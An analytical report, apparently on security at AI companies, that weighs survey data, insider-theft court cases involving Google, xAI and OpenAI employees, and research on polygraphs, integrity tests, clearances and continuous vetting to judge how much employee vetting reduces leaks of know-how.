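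The same arithmetic suggests a limit to what engineers will share. If a method gives its owner an advantage worth $1 million, no ordinary favour is worth as much in return, and a sensible engineer keeps quiet. Engineers who think this way would trade many small fixes and few important secrets. This may partly explain why senior managers, who were thinking about whole innovations, did not rate conversation highly. They may also have been unaware of much of what their engineers discussed.

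These engineers would be hard for a vetter to classify. They deliberately gave proprietary know-how to competitors, as insider thieves do, but they often helped their employers, who received useful know-how in return. A review of their outside contacts would have found many employees of rival firms without revealing anyone who meant harm. The same review at an AI laboratory would probably find that most researchers have friends at other laboratories.

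An AI researcher's incentives may conflict more with the employer's interests than a steel engineer's do. The researcher gains a reputation, a friend or a future job offer by saying something interesting at dinner, while the harm falls on the employer.

### How long know-how stayed private

Edwin Mansfield, in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), gathered data from 100 American firms on how soon rivals learned of their plans and technology. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, and the detailed nature and operation of a new product or process within about a year. Levin and colleagues report that the typical answer for new products was six to twelve months in nine of the ten industries Mansfield surveyed.

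A year is somewhat longer than the six and ten months assumed for the two unvetted secrets in the model. Mansfield's figure covers all routes together and doesn't separate out theft, but it gives a rough idea of how soon secrets might leak even with vetting. If ordinary routes alone would expose an AI method after 12 months on average, and theft occurred at the same rate as all of them combined, the method would last six months without vetting. Vetting that stopped 40% of theft would extend this to 7.5 months, and perfect vetting to 12.

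A firm that knows how a rival's process works still needs time before it can run that process itself. Levin and colleagues asked how long a firm would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to affect the market. For a typical unpatented process, the median answer was a year or less in 74 of 129 lines of business. For a major unpatented process, the median was a year or less in only 22 lines, and one to three years in 84.

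Managers in 110 of 127 lines of business also estimated that copying a major unpatented process would cost more than half of what the innovator had spent on research and development. A firm that learned only the general idea would therefore still have most of the work to do. Managers usually thought that only a few firms could copy such a process at all, most often three to five.

These figures support the earlier argument that theft can do more harm than gossip, because stolen code, settings and records of failed experiments may save the recipient much of that extra time and money.

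*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later study, uses citations to follow ideas between firms and finds longer delays, most commonly 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are compatible with Mansfield's figure of one year, because a citation appears only after someone has learned of an idea, used it and published the result, which can easily be years after the first leak.

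### Why the two groups disagree

RAND's experts put careless conversation among the most serious risks, while the managers ranked conversation last of seven methods. This is partly because the managers described what had helped firms learn, which they were in a position to know, while the security experts described what an attacker might take from a company. Defenders rarely find out what an attacker learned or whether it was useful.

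The two lists of routes also have little in common. Levin and colleagues asked about ordinary business methods. They did not ask about bribery, planted employees or break-ins, and managers might not have answered honestly if they had. RAND's list leaves out independent research, licensing and published papers. As a result, no one has rated both theft and independent rediscovery on the same scale.

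The managers' ratings cannot fill the gap, because they do not measure each method's share of all learning. Treating them as shares would put independent research at about a sixth, but a rating of four does not mean twice as effective as a rating of two, and firms may seldom use a very effective method. Any rating added for theft would be a guess.

The technology also matters, because a compact AI idea is easier to describe over dinner than a chemical plant or a steel furnace. On this point the security experts, who were thinking about AI, are probably a better guide than managers who were thinking about manufacturing forty years ago.

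The managers may be the better guide on rediscovery, since RAND did not ask its experts to rate it. Rival AI laboratories read the same papers and work on many of the same problems, so their own research is probably at least as important a source of know-how as it was in the industries of the 1980s. Both corrections give more weight to routes that vetting barely affects. A claim that vetting could prevent a large share of losses would need evidence that theft is common, or that thieves obtain secrets rivals could not get by other routes.

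## Cases of theft by employees and what vetting could have seen

Court cases show that some AI employees steal secrets, and the filings usually give exact dates. Those dates help show whether a check before hiring would have found anything, and whether later warning signs came early enough to act on. Three cases at American AI companies are detailed enough for this. A jury has convicted one of the employees, while the accusations against the other two are unproven. What each employee was accused of taking also matters, because many of an AI company's secrets have little to do with training methods.

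### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on software that helps graphics chips run AI workloads efficiently. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he began copying confidential files three years later, on 21 May 2022. He pasted text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors eventually counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

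The indictment describes no suspicious conduct before the copying began, so a background check in 2019 would probably have cleared him. Signs of trouble appeared later, but his employer could not see all of them.

| Date | Event | Who might have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Ding starts uploading files | Google's network security staff |
| June 2022 | A Chinese start-up offers him the post of chief technology officer | Hardly anyone outside the start-up |
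| October 2022 to March 2023 | He stays in China and meets investors | Google, if it had checked his travel |
| May 2023 | The uploads stop, and by the end of the month he is running his own Chinese start-up, Zhisuan | Anyone who looked into his outside business interests |
| November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | The audience |
| December 2023 | He uploads more files, books a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigns | Google, which detects the new upload within a week |

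The long stay in China was probably the first sign that continued vetting could have picked up. According to the indictment, he had already stolen design specifications for the software that manages Google's AI chips around 1 June 2022, nearly five months before the trip. He took the chip specifications at various times up to April 2023, so questions about the trip might have prevented some of those thefts.

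Google would first have had to know about the trip. It already told staff to report remote work from abroad and limited the network access of employees travelling to China. But a colleague allegedly scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance while he was away, making him appear to be at work. A government investigator could perhaps have checked border records, which a private employer generally cannot see. Google also described Ding as a junior employee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). If the closest vetting had been reserved for senior researchers, he might not have received it.

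Questioning Ding did not reveal his earlier uploads either. When a Google investigator asked about the December upload, he said he had wanted evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google found the earlier uploads three weeks later, when it learned of the Beijing presentation and searched his network history.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on 1 September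 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The Justice Department has appealed to restore the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding has appealed the theft conviction.

Chhabria found overwhelming evidence that when Ding uploaded the files, he meant to benefit himself and the company he was forming. The evidence suggested a plan to make money from the Chinese government only for the period between September and December 2023, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), and nothing at trial indicated that his Chinese colleagues worked for that government. On this account, a check designed to find agents of a foreign state would have had nothing to find while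 he was copying the files.

Most of what the former Google engineer took was not an algorithmic secret. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the designs of Google's own AI chips, its graphics-chip systems, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The list includes no recipe for training a model. The software comes closest to an algorithmic secret, because managing chips better makes training cheaper.

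### Xuechen Li at xAI

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, alleges a loss much closer to an algorithmic secret. Li, the engineer it accuses, had a doctorate from Stanford and joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 early engineers. He helped to train the company's model, Grok, and had access to components across all of its technology. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system on 25 July 2025, and that he renamed and compressed the files and deleted logs to hide the copying. Bloomberg Law's account of the accusation, *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), refers to the "entire code base", which would normally include many of a company's training methods.

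xAI says that Li admitted the copying in writing and in meetings with his lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing, and the suit against him was still active in June 2026.

xAI already ran background checks on employees who might have access to its data. If the allegations are true, those checks failed to stop Li, but it is hard to see what they should have found. The copying came 17 months after he joined. He had already accepted a job at OpenAI, and he resigned three days later. The alleged beneficiary was an American competitor, so a review of foreign contacts would have been beside the point. His finances would not have looked alarming either, since he had just received about $7 million from selling xAI shares, with the company's help.

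Money problems do matter outside AI companies. Taiwan says that Chinese operatives search social media for indebted soldiers, lend them money and then press them for secrets (Martin and Heijmans, 2026, *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying*). But engineers at leading AI companies are often rich, and debt checks were designed for people on government salaries.

A routine review of security logs on 11 August exposed the alleged copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. That was 17 days after the alleged upload and eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI. OpenAI says that he never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. If both companies are right, log monitoring prevented much of the harm even though vetting had failed.

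The same job move involved a second possible leak. Li gave a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him, and xAI sued OpenAI over it, claiming that OpenAI wanted secrets behind Grok 4. Judge Rita Lin permanently dismissed that suit in June 2026. The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026) reports that she ruled this way because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, and because employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work. Even a perfect check on Li's honesty would not have ruled out a leak of this kind, since honest candidates also have to describe their past work.

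### The recording device at OpenAI

OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room. Federal prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who was an engineer at the company, with hiding it there in toilet paper. OpenAI dismissed him, according to the Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). No court has yet decided whether he did it.

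According to AsiaOne, a court filing also alleges that Alfozan used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

A review of foreign contacts would have had a better chance of working in this case than in the other two. If Alfozan knew the royal before OpenAI hired him, an investigator might have asked about the relationship. If the approach came later, only continued checks or a duty to report such contacts could have helped, and someone planning to bug a conference room might not have reported it. His nationality alone would have been little reason to suspect him, since presumably most Saudi engineers who work abroad aren't spies.

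The target was probably not an algorithmic secret. Anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see technical details of many projects, although the company says it keeps its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. An engineer who wanted training methods would probably have started with the code and internal documents. A microphone among executives seems better suited to learning about deals and plans, though executives also discuss research and could mention a compact idea in a meeting.

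### The Nvidia affair

In a hypothetical case, the chief executive of a chip company admits to an affair with an executive at another company. US officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her and that she was passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage. The chip company's board investigates and does not think the affair compromised company secrets or national security. The chief executive later leaves the post.

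Better hiring checks would have made no difference in this case, because Huang founded the company and was not hired. A duty to report close relationships might have helped, if Huang had complied and someone had been in a position to act on the report. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security officer raises concerns, an executive may be too emotionally invested to listen. The US intelligence community raised concerns about this relationship, but Huang kept his access to senior officials. According to the board, no secrets were lost, so the case is better evidence of how reporting can fail than of how know-how leaks.

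### Job offers and departures

All three employees had a possible new job. Ding was discussing a post at one Chinese start-up before he founded another, Li had accepted an offer from OpenAI, and Alfozan's royal contact was allegedly trying to recruit him. But nearly every good AI researcher gets job offers several times a year, so it is hard to use them as a warning sign that separates theft from ordinary moves between companies.

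Larger studies outside AI found a similar link. Researchers at CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed 48 cases in which insiders stole intellectual property. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) describes two common types of thief. One acts alone, often feels entitled to work they helped create, and takes it to a new job or business. The other recruits colleagues to gather material for a larger plan, such as starting a rival company. Much of what xAI alleges about Li fits the first type, and someone who feels entitled to their code may not think of taking it as stealing.

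In a follow-up paper, Moore, Hanley and Mundie (2012) reported that many of the insiders who stole intellectual property did so within 30 days of leaving. They recommended that employers monitor departing staff's activity on company systems more closely during that month. This monitoring applies to everyone who resigns and costs little compared with investigating every employee's life.

A check of the 30 days before Ding resigned on 26 December 2023 would have covered the files he uploaded on 2 December but missed the more than 500 he uploaded between May 2022 and May 2023. Google found those earlier uploads because it had kept the logs and went back through all of them. Alfozan had not resigned when agents arrested him, so a check triggered by resignation would not have started.

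### A longer record of American spies

There are many more cases in national security, and the government had already vetted most of the offenders. Katherine Herbig of PERSEREC, a US Defense Department personnel security research centre, collected 209 cases from public sources in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017). That is about three a year. The cases include leaks, illegal exports and economic espionage as well as classic spying for a foreign state.

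An earlier edition, *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), reports that among people who began spying after 1990, about 63% held a security clearance and two thirds had volunteered rather than being recruited.

The 63% mostly reflects who has access to secrets, so it is weak evidence against vetting. People without clearances rarely have anything classified to sell, so cleared people would make up most of the list even if clearances worked very well. A fair test would compare cleared and uncleared people with the same access, but governments try not to give uncleared people that access.

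The share of spies who volunteered is more useful. An investigator may find a recruit's contact with a foreign service, but a volunteer has no such contact until he or she decides to make it, which can happen long after the last interview. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA since 1962 when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and first approached Soviet intelligence in 1979. Ana Montes is an important exception. She agreed to help Cuba in 1984, a year before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency as an analyst, so she already intended to spy when the agency hired her, and the agency did not detect it.

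Some of the record supports asking about foreign ties, at least for posts where a foreign state is the main worry. Herbig found that offenders after 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to have foreign attachments, and so to spy from divided loyalties. The case for financial checks looks weaker, since 80% of the post-1990 offenders received no payment. But some of them may have hoped for money and been stopped before they got any, so debts could still have been a motive.

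It is unclear how well this applies to AI companies. A government employee who sells secrets has few lawful ways to profit from the same knowledge, whereas an AI researcher can move to a better-paid job with a competitor and take everything they remember. This probably reduces the temptation to steal files and increases the amount of know-how that leaves legally.

### Who is missing from the records

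Case records include only thieves who were caught, so skilled thieves and agents of capable states are less likely to appear in them. Companies may also prefer to settle a theft quietly, especially before a stock-market listing. The true number of thefts is therefore higher than the number of cases, but nobody knows by how much.

Court cases also overrepresent file copying, because it leaves evidence in computer logs, which is where Google and xAI both found theirs. An engineer who memorises a training recipe or explains it to a friend leaves no log, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the secret was shared. Court cases therefore probably understate how often people leak secrets compact enough to remember.

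Counting espionage convictions also distorts estimates of how much know-how reaches China. The Justice Department called Ding's conviction the first ever on AI-related economic espionage charges. Seven months later the judge reversed that part of the verdict. The count fell from one to zero, and could return to one after the appeal, even though Ding had still taken the same files and planned to use them in China.

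The most serious gap in the evidence on vetting is that nobody can count the people it stopped. Suppose 20 would-be thieves apply to a company, and investigators catch a quarter of those who are hired. If vetting rejects none of the 20, investigators will catch five thieves. If it rejects 16, they will catch one. Every known thief passed vetting in both cases, but in the second case vetting prevented 80% of the thefts. People who never applied because they expected to be vetted can't be counted either.

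This gap also affects the finding that intent usually develops after hiring. If checks keep out some people who already plan to steal, those who remain will mostly be people who changed later. Planted agents will also be underrepresented in the records if they are harder to catch than disgruntled engineers. Both effects would make intent at entry look rarer than it is. The distortion should be smaller for AI companies whose checks were light, so Ding's three years without known wrongdoing are somewhat better evidence that intent developed after hiring than Ames's 23.

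Guards, access restrictions and automated monitoring did not stop one junior engineer from taking 14,000 pages from a company. A check before hiring would probably have cleared both Ding and Li, each of whom was caught through logs. Checks repeated after hiring would have had something to find in Ding's case and perhaps in Alfozan's. Together, these cases favour continued vetting and exit monitoring over longer questionnaires for applicants.

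How much theft a hiring check can prevent depends on how many thieves already plan to steal when they apply. If a quarter do, and the check catches all of them, it would prevent 25% of theft. In the model, the engineering recipe would then stay secret for 12 months on average instead of ten, and the compact idea for 6.4 months instead of six. The quarter is only an illustration, and no real check catches everyone. To prevent more than that quarter of theft, a hiring check would have to predict which honest applicants will steal years later.

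## How accurately screening identifies future spies and thieves

Predicting theft is hard mainly because theft is rare. A screening test can look accurate when half of the people taking it are guilty and still be nearly useless when only one in a thousand is. The share of AI researchers who would steal secrets is probably much closer to one in a thousand.

### The arithmetic of rare events

A screen's results depend on its sensitivity (the share of future thieves it flags), its false positive rate (the share of honest people it flags) and the base rate (the share of people screened who will steal).

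Suppose a company has 2,000 researchers, two of whom will steal secrets, and its screen flags 80% of thieves and 16% of honest researchers. On average, it will flag 1.6 of the two thieves and about 320 of the 1,998 honest researchers. A flagged researcher therefore has about a 1 in 200 chance of being a thief.

If 1,000 of the 2,000 were thieves, the same screen would catch 800 of them and wrongly flag 160 other people, so 83% of those flagged would be thieves. A method that helps police question a few suspects may therefore be of little use to an employer checking its whole staff.

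The company also learns little when a researcher passes the screen, because nearly all researchers are honest anyway. Passing lowers the chance that a researcher is a thief from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200. There is still a 36% chance that at least one of the two thieves passes.

If the company dismissed everyone it flagged, it would lose 16% of its researchers. Putting the flagged group through a second screen with the same error rates would reduce it to about 51 honest people and 1.3 thieves, and a third would leave eight honest people and one thief. Together, the three screens would miss about half of the thieves. These figures assume that each screen's mistakes are independent of the others', which is doubtful. An engineer with close family in China could fail a review of contacts, a questionnaire and an interview for the same innocent reason.

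AI laboratories employ many people with foreign ties. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A screen that treats foreign ties as a warning sign would probably have a high false positive rate among them. A false positive could itself cause a leak, because a researcher who loses their job over it might join a foreign competitor and take what they know.

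### Evidence from the polygraph

The polygraph is one of the few screening tools with a large research literature. It records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. Several US agencies use it on their staff, though the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from doing so.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies. All concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes that volunteers committed and then lied about. Four of them simulated screening by asking more general questions after the incident. Only one field study directly addressed the screening of job applicants, and the council considered it flawed.

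Screening questions are vaguer than questions about a specific incident, such as whether someone took a file home yesterday, so their answers are less clear. An honest employee asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may worry about a remark at dinner years ago. Screening applicants is harder still, because the examiner has to infer future conduct from past conduct of a different kind. For example, the council asked whether past drug use predicts spying.

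The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents detect lies well above chance but well below perfection, at least among people who have not trained to beat them. It expected screening to be less accurate. As an illustration, it imagined an employer with 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. It generously assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen liar would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person 90% of the time.

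| How the examiner sets the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail | Loyal share of all who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 99.5% |
| To spare loyal employees | 2 | 8 | 39 | 95% |

The stricter setting has the same error rates as the screen in the example of 2,000 researchers. The lenient setting wrongly fails few people but passes most of the spies. The council judged the polygraph too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. The same trade-off applies to any method of similar accuracy, and the council found no alternative that performed better.

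In practice, several agencies seemed to prefer the lenient setting. The Defense Department reported in 2001 that 290 of 8,784 people who took a counterintelligence polygraph, about 3%, gave significant responses or useful information. The National Research Council thought that Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have passed three such tests during his 15 years of spying. The CIA, by contrast, at one point had several hundred officers with unresolved results, which in effect suspended them, sometimes for years, and badly damaged morale.

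Training can also make a polygraph less accurate, because people can consciously alter all the responses it measures. The council worried most about spies with strong motives and good resources, so a polygraph may work worst on agents sent by a capable state.

The evidence does not seem to have improved much since 2003. In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed newer research on the most common type of polygraph test and found that the quality of the research had changed little and that the council's conclusions still stood. *Analyzing Iacono's Thought Experiment* (2019), an article in the American Polygraph Association's journal, critically examined one of their arguments. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar's review concerned criminal investigations and court evidence, not employee screening. But screening is harder,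 so weak evidence on investigations gives little reason for confidence in screening.

The US Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, narrowed its use of the polygraph. It had once expected to test more than 20,000 employees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*, a rule requiring specific causes for testing reduced that number to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007.

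### Written tests of honesty

Private employers often use integrity tests, which are questionnaires about honesty, attitudes to theft or related personality traits. Researchers usually report how well these tests work as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) combined 665 such results and found an average correlation with misconduct at work of about 0.47 after statistical corrections. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) set stricter standards for including studies and relied less on research by companies that sell the tests. Its corrected average, from 104 studies, was 0.32. Ones and colleagues disputed the lower estimates in a published reply.

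Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that test scores had a correlation of 0.42 with misconduct that employees reported themselves, but only 0.15 with misconduct in employers' records. Part of the gap may arise because people who are candid about bad behaviour on the test are also candid in a later survey. Employers' records also miss any misconduct that the employer never discovered.

These correlations are easier to interpret in a hypothetical workforce split evenly into better-behaved and worse-behaved halves, with test scores following a bell curve in each. If a test with a correlation of 0.42 flagged 16% of the better-behaved half, it would flag about 47% of the worse-behaved half. A test with a correlation of 0.15 that also flagged 16% of the better-behaved half would flag only about 24% of the worse-behaved half, so most of the people an employer wanted to avoid would pass.

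The most convincing studies are predictive, meaning that researchers test applicants and compare the scores with their later behaviour at work. In predictive studies of applicants that did not rely on self-reports, Ones and colleagues found that the tests predicted disruptive behaviour in general better than they predicted theft alone.

Espionage is probably harder to predict than lateness, absence or petty theft, which are common enough for researchers to compare hundreds of offenders with their colleagues. Herbig's record of American spies has about three cases a year nationwide, too few to show which questionnaire answers predict spying.

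People who steal secrets may also be quite different from people who steal from a till. Someone who steals from a till may be impulsive, which a questionnaire can detect. Copying documents for a year without attracting attention takes patience and self-control, which a personality test might count in an applicant's favour. An engineer who regards the code they wrote as their own could truthfully answer that they would never steal, and a planted agent would give the answers the employer wants.

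### Clearance denials

Government clearances are the nearest existing equivalent to the strict vetting that some people propose for AI laboratories. The published figures do not justify treating the number of people refused a clearance as a measure of the risk removed.

In fiscal year 2014, the National Security Agency reported a security clearance denial rate of 9.2%, the CIA 6.5% and the FBI 0.1%, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which published the rates, warned that they might not be comparable. One reason, according to Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, is that the FBI and the State Department may drop an applicant during an earlier suitability review, which they do not count as a denial.

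There is no reliable current rate of security clearance denials for the whole government. The intelligence director's office redacted the denial figures for fiscal 2019 and has not released a later report. The best substitute Jones found comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal background investigations. In fiscal 2021, its Defense Department adjudicators closed 836,461 cases and recorded 1,810 denials or revocations, or 0.22%. Not all of those cases were about clearances, so this rate is only a rough guide.

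More recent statistics are also flawed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for spring 2024 and found that 63% were inaccurate or incomplete (*Personnel Security Clearances*, 2025).

Most people refused a clearance would never have stolen anything, so even a perfect count of denials would not measure how many thefts were prevented. Many denials are for financial problems, and although debt may make someone easier to bribe, few people in debt sell secrets. Jones describes a set of 486 contractor denials from 2017, of which 378 cited financial problems and only 33 cited foreign influence, with some citing several reasons. ClearanceJobs, a site for job seekers with clearances, reports that financial issues outnumbered all others combined in one year's 627 appeal cases.

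If one in 1,000 cleared employees would become a spy, and the people refused were ten times as likely to do so, the 1,810 denials and revocations would have prevented about 18 cases of spying. The National Research Council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. At that base rate, with the same tenfold risk, the 1,810 decisions would have prevented about 0.2 cases. The number of denials does not indicate which estimate is closer, and it excludes people who withdrew or never applied.

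### What continuous vetting has flagged

The US government used to reinvestigate cleared staff every several years. It now relies mainly on continuous vetting, in which automated record checks alert security staff to new information. DCSA retired its routine reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. By then agencies had enrolled 78% of the vetted workforce in continuous vetting, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

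*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, reports that the system's alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the spring of 2025. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* (Jones) estimates, by measuring the bars on an official chart, that new alerts peaked near 125,000 in the summer of 2025 and fell to about 53,000 in the first quarter of 2026. Officials have not explained the fall, which seems too large and too fast to reflect a real change in federal employees' trustworthiness.

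Jones puts the rate at about 1.13 new alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, a company that enrolled 2,000 researchers would receive about 90 alerts a year. If two of those researchers were thieves and each set off one alert, the other 88 or so would be about researchers who weren't thieves.

An alert means only that someone should look at new information. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter and rated 92% of them low risk and 2%, or about 10,000, high risk, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). That total is several times larger than the figures on DCSA's chart, so the two agencies evidently count alerts differently. Neither set of figures includes the number of spies or thieves that the alerts exposed.

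The backlog of alerts that need a fuller investigation reached 27,000 cases in the spring of 2026, up from 9,000 earlier in the quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). An employee who is copying files can continue while an alert waits to be investigated. The council rated its own progress on managing risk as "Poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting were late.

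Agencies that use the system are more positive. GAO surveyed 45 of them, and most reported that continuous vetting had helped, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*. But the benefits they could report included lower costs, greater efficiency and reduced risk, so this is weak evidence that vetting stopped anyone from stealing.

Record checks might be less useful to an AI company than to the government. They can reveal an arrest or an unpaid debt, but neither Ding nor Li is known to have had such a record before the copying began.

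### Deterrence, exposure and early help

Defenders of vetting can accept all of this and still argue that vetting deters theft. Someone who expects questions about money and foreign contacts may decide not to apply, or an employee may decide that selling a secret is too risky. Deterrence can work even when the test is poor, provided that people believe in it.

Based on field reports and indirect evidence, the National Research Council thought that the polygraph probably deterred some violations and prompted some confessions. It found surprisingly little research on what makes deterrence work. It also warned that faith in the test can weaken security if managers relax other precautions because everyone has passed.

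There is clearer testimony that vetting discourages honest people. The Performance Accountability Council says that many otherwise qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the long waits and paperwork. A planted agent who is paid to wait seems less likely to give up. Vetting probably deters opportunists better than planted agents, but many opportunists decide to steal secrets only after they are hired. By then, the fear of being caught through the company's logs may deter them more than the memory of a background check.

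The evidence that investigators can uncover hidden problems is stronger. Of the 486 contractors refused clearances in the 2017 figures, 165 had already received temporary ones. Jones reports that 151 of these people had undisclosed problems that the initial checks missed and the full investigation found. A full investigation can, for example, expose debts that a recruiter might exploit. Nobody knows how many of the 151 a recruiter would have approached, or how many would have agreed to help.

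Vetting might also lead an employer to help someone before they become desperate. This works only if employees can admit a problem without expecting to lose their jobs. The government's record on mental health is encouraging. Between 2012 and 2018, about 47,000 Defense Department clearance decisions involved psychological issues, and only 12 people lost or were denied a clearance for those issues alone, according to figures Jones cites. The department can also grant a conditional clearance to someone with debts or a drinking problem if it thinks it can manage the risk. An AI company could copy this approach, for example by promising not to dismiss an engineer who promptly reports a blackmail attempt. The idea is sensible, but there seems to be no study of whether such help reduces theft or spying.

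### Why nobody has measured the fraction prevented

No published study appears to support an estimate of the fraction of thefts that vetting prevents. Martin and Mercer (2025) note in *I'm Sorry Dave* that many established personnel security practices rest on only limited evidence.

It would be difficult to test directly whether vetting reduces theft. An employer would have to vet one group of staff, leave a similar group unvetted, and give both the same access to secrets. If one unvetted person in 1,000 stole each year and vetting halved that rate, the employer would need about 47,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, even if it discovered every theft. No AI laboratory is large enough, and a government is very unlikely to agree to leave half of its intelligence officers unvetted.

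The available evidence can at least show what it would take for vetting to prevent a given share of thefts. Suppose, as before, that a quarter of eventual thieves already plan to steal when they apply. A hiring test as good as the council's generous version of the polygraph would prevent 20% of all thefts at the strict setting and 5% at the lenient one. To reach the 40% used in the model's examples, deterrence and continued checks would have to prevent a quarter of the thefts that remained after the strict test.

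## Statistical studies of job moves, secrecy orders and industrial espionage

Economists have studied how know-how leaves companies in industries other than AI, usually one route at a time. Some used patent records to follow engineers between employers, and others linked East German intelligence files to the productivity of whole industries. The espionage research matters most for vetting because it is the strongest statistical evidence that recruited insiders can affect a country's economy. But none of this work compares theft with ordinary leakage of the same secrets, so it does not directly measure theft's share of leakage, s.

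### Following engineers through their patents

A patent lists its inventors, its owner, its filing date and the earlier patents it builds on. Researchers can use this information to trace where knowledge went. If a company begins citing a rival's patents soon after hiring one of the rival's engineers, that engineer may have brought the knowledge.

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, studied patents that cited important semiconductor inventions. In some regions, above all Silicon Valley, these patents tended to come from near the original invention. Almeida and Kogut also tracked patent holders who changed employers and found that their moves influenced how knowledge spread locally. Engineers who change jobs tend to stay in the same area, so a company's know-how may reach its neighbours long before it reaches anyone abroad.

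Patent citations are an imperfect measure of how knowledge spreads. Patents are public, so an engineer can cite one after only reading it. Knowledge can also pass without a citation, since a company that stole a method is unlikely to cite its owner. And a trade secret has no patent to cite. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, found no patents in 75% of company-years for listed companies in high-technology industries. This kind of research would miss most unpublished AI training methods.

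Companies also tend to hire from rivals whose work they already follow, and might have cited those rivals without the hires. To isolate the effect of hiring on citations, researchers need something that changes how often engineers move but is unrelated to the technology.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

Michigan provided such a change, apparently by mistake. A 1905 state law had voided non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a competitor for some time after they leave. In March 1985 the state passed an antitrust reform that repealed this law. Legislative staff wrote more than 20 pages of analysis of the bill without mentioning non-competes, and a Michigan labour lawyer later recalled that the change came "out of the blue". Within two years the legislature had to pass rules on how long and how broadly the agreements could apply.

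Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, compared inventors in Michigan with inventors in states that still did not enforce non-competes. They inferred job moves from patents, since an inventor whose patents belong first to one company and then to another has probably changed employer. Comparing the states before and after 1985 removes any national trend in job moves, and they also allowed for changes in Michigan's car industry.

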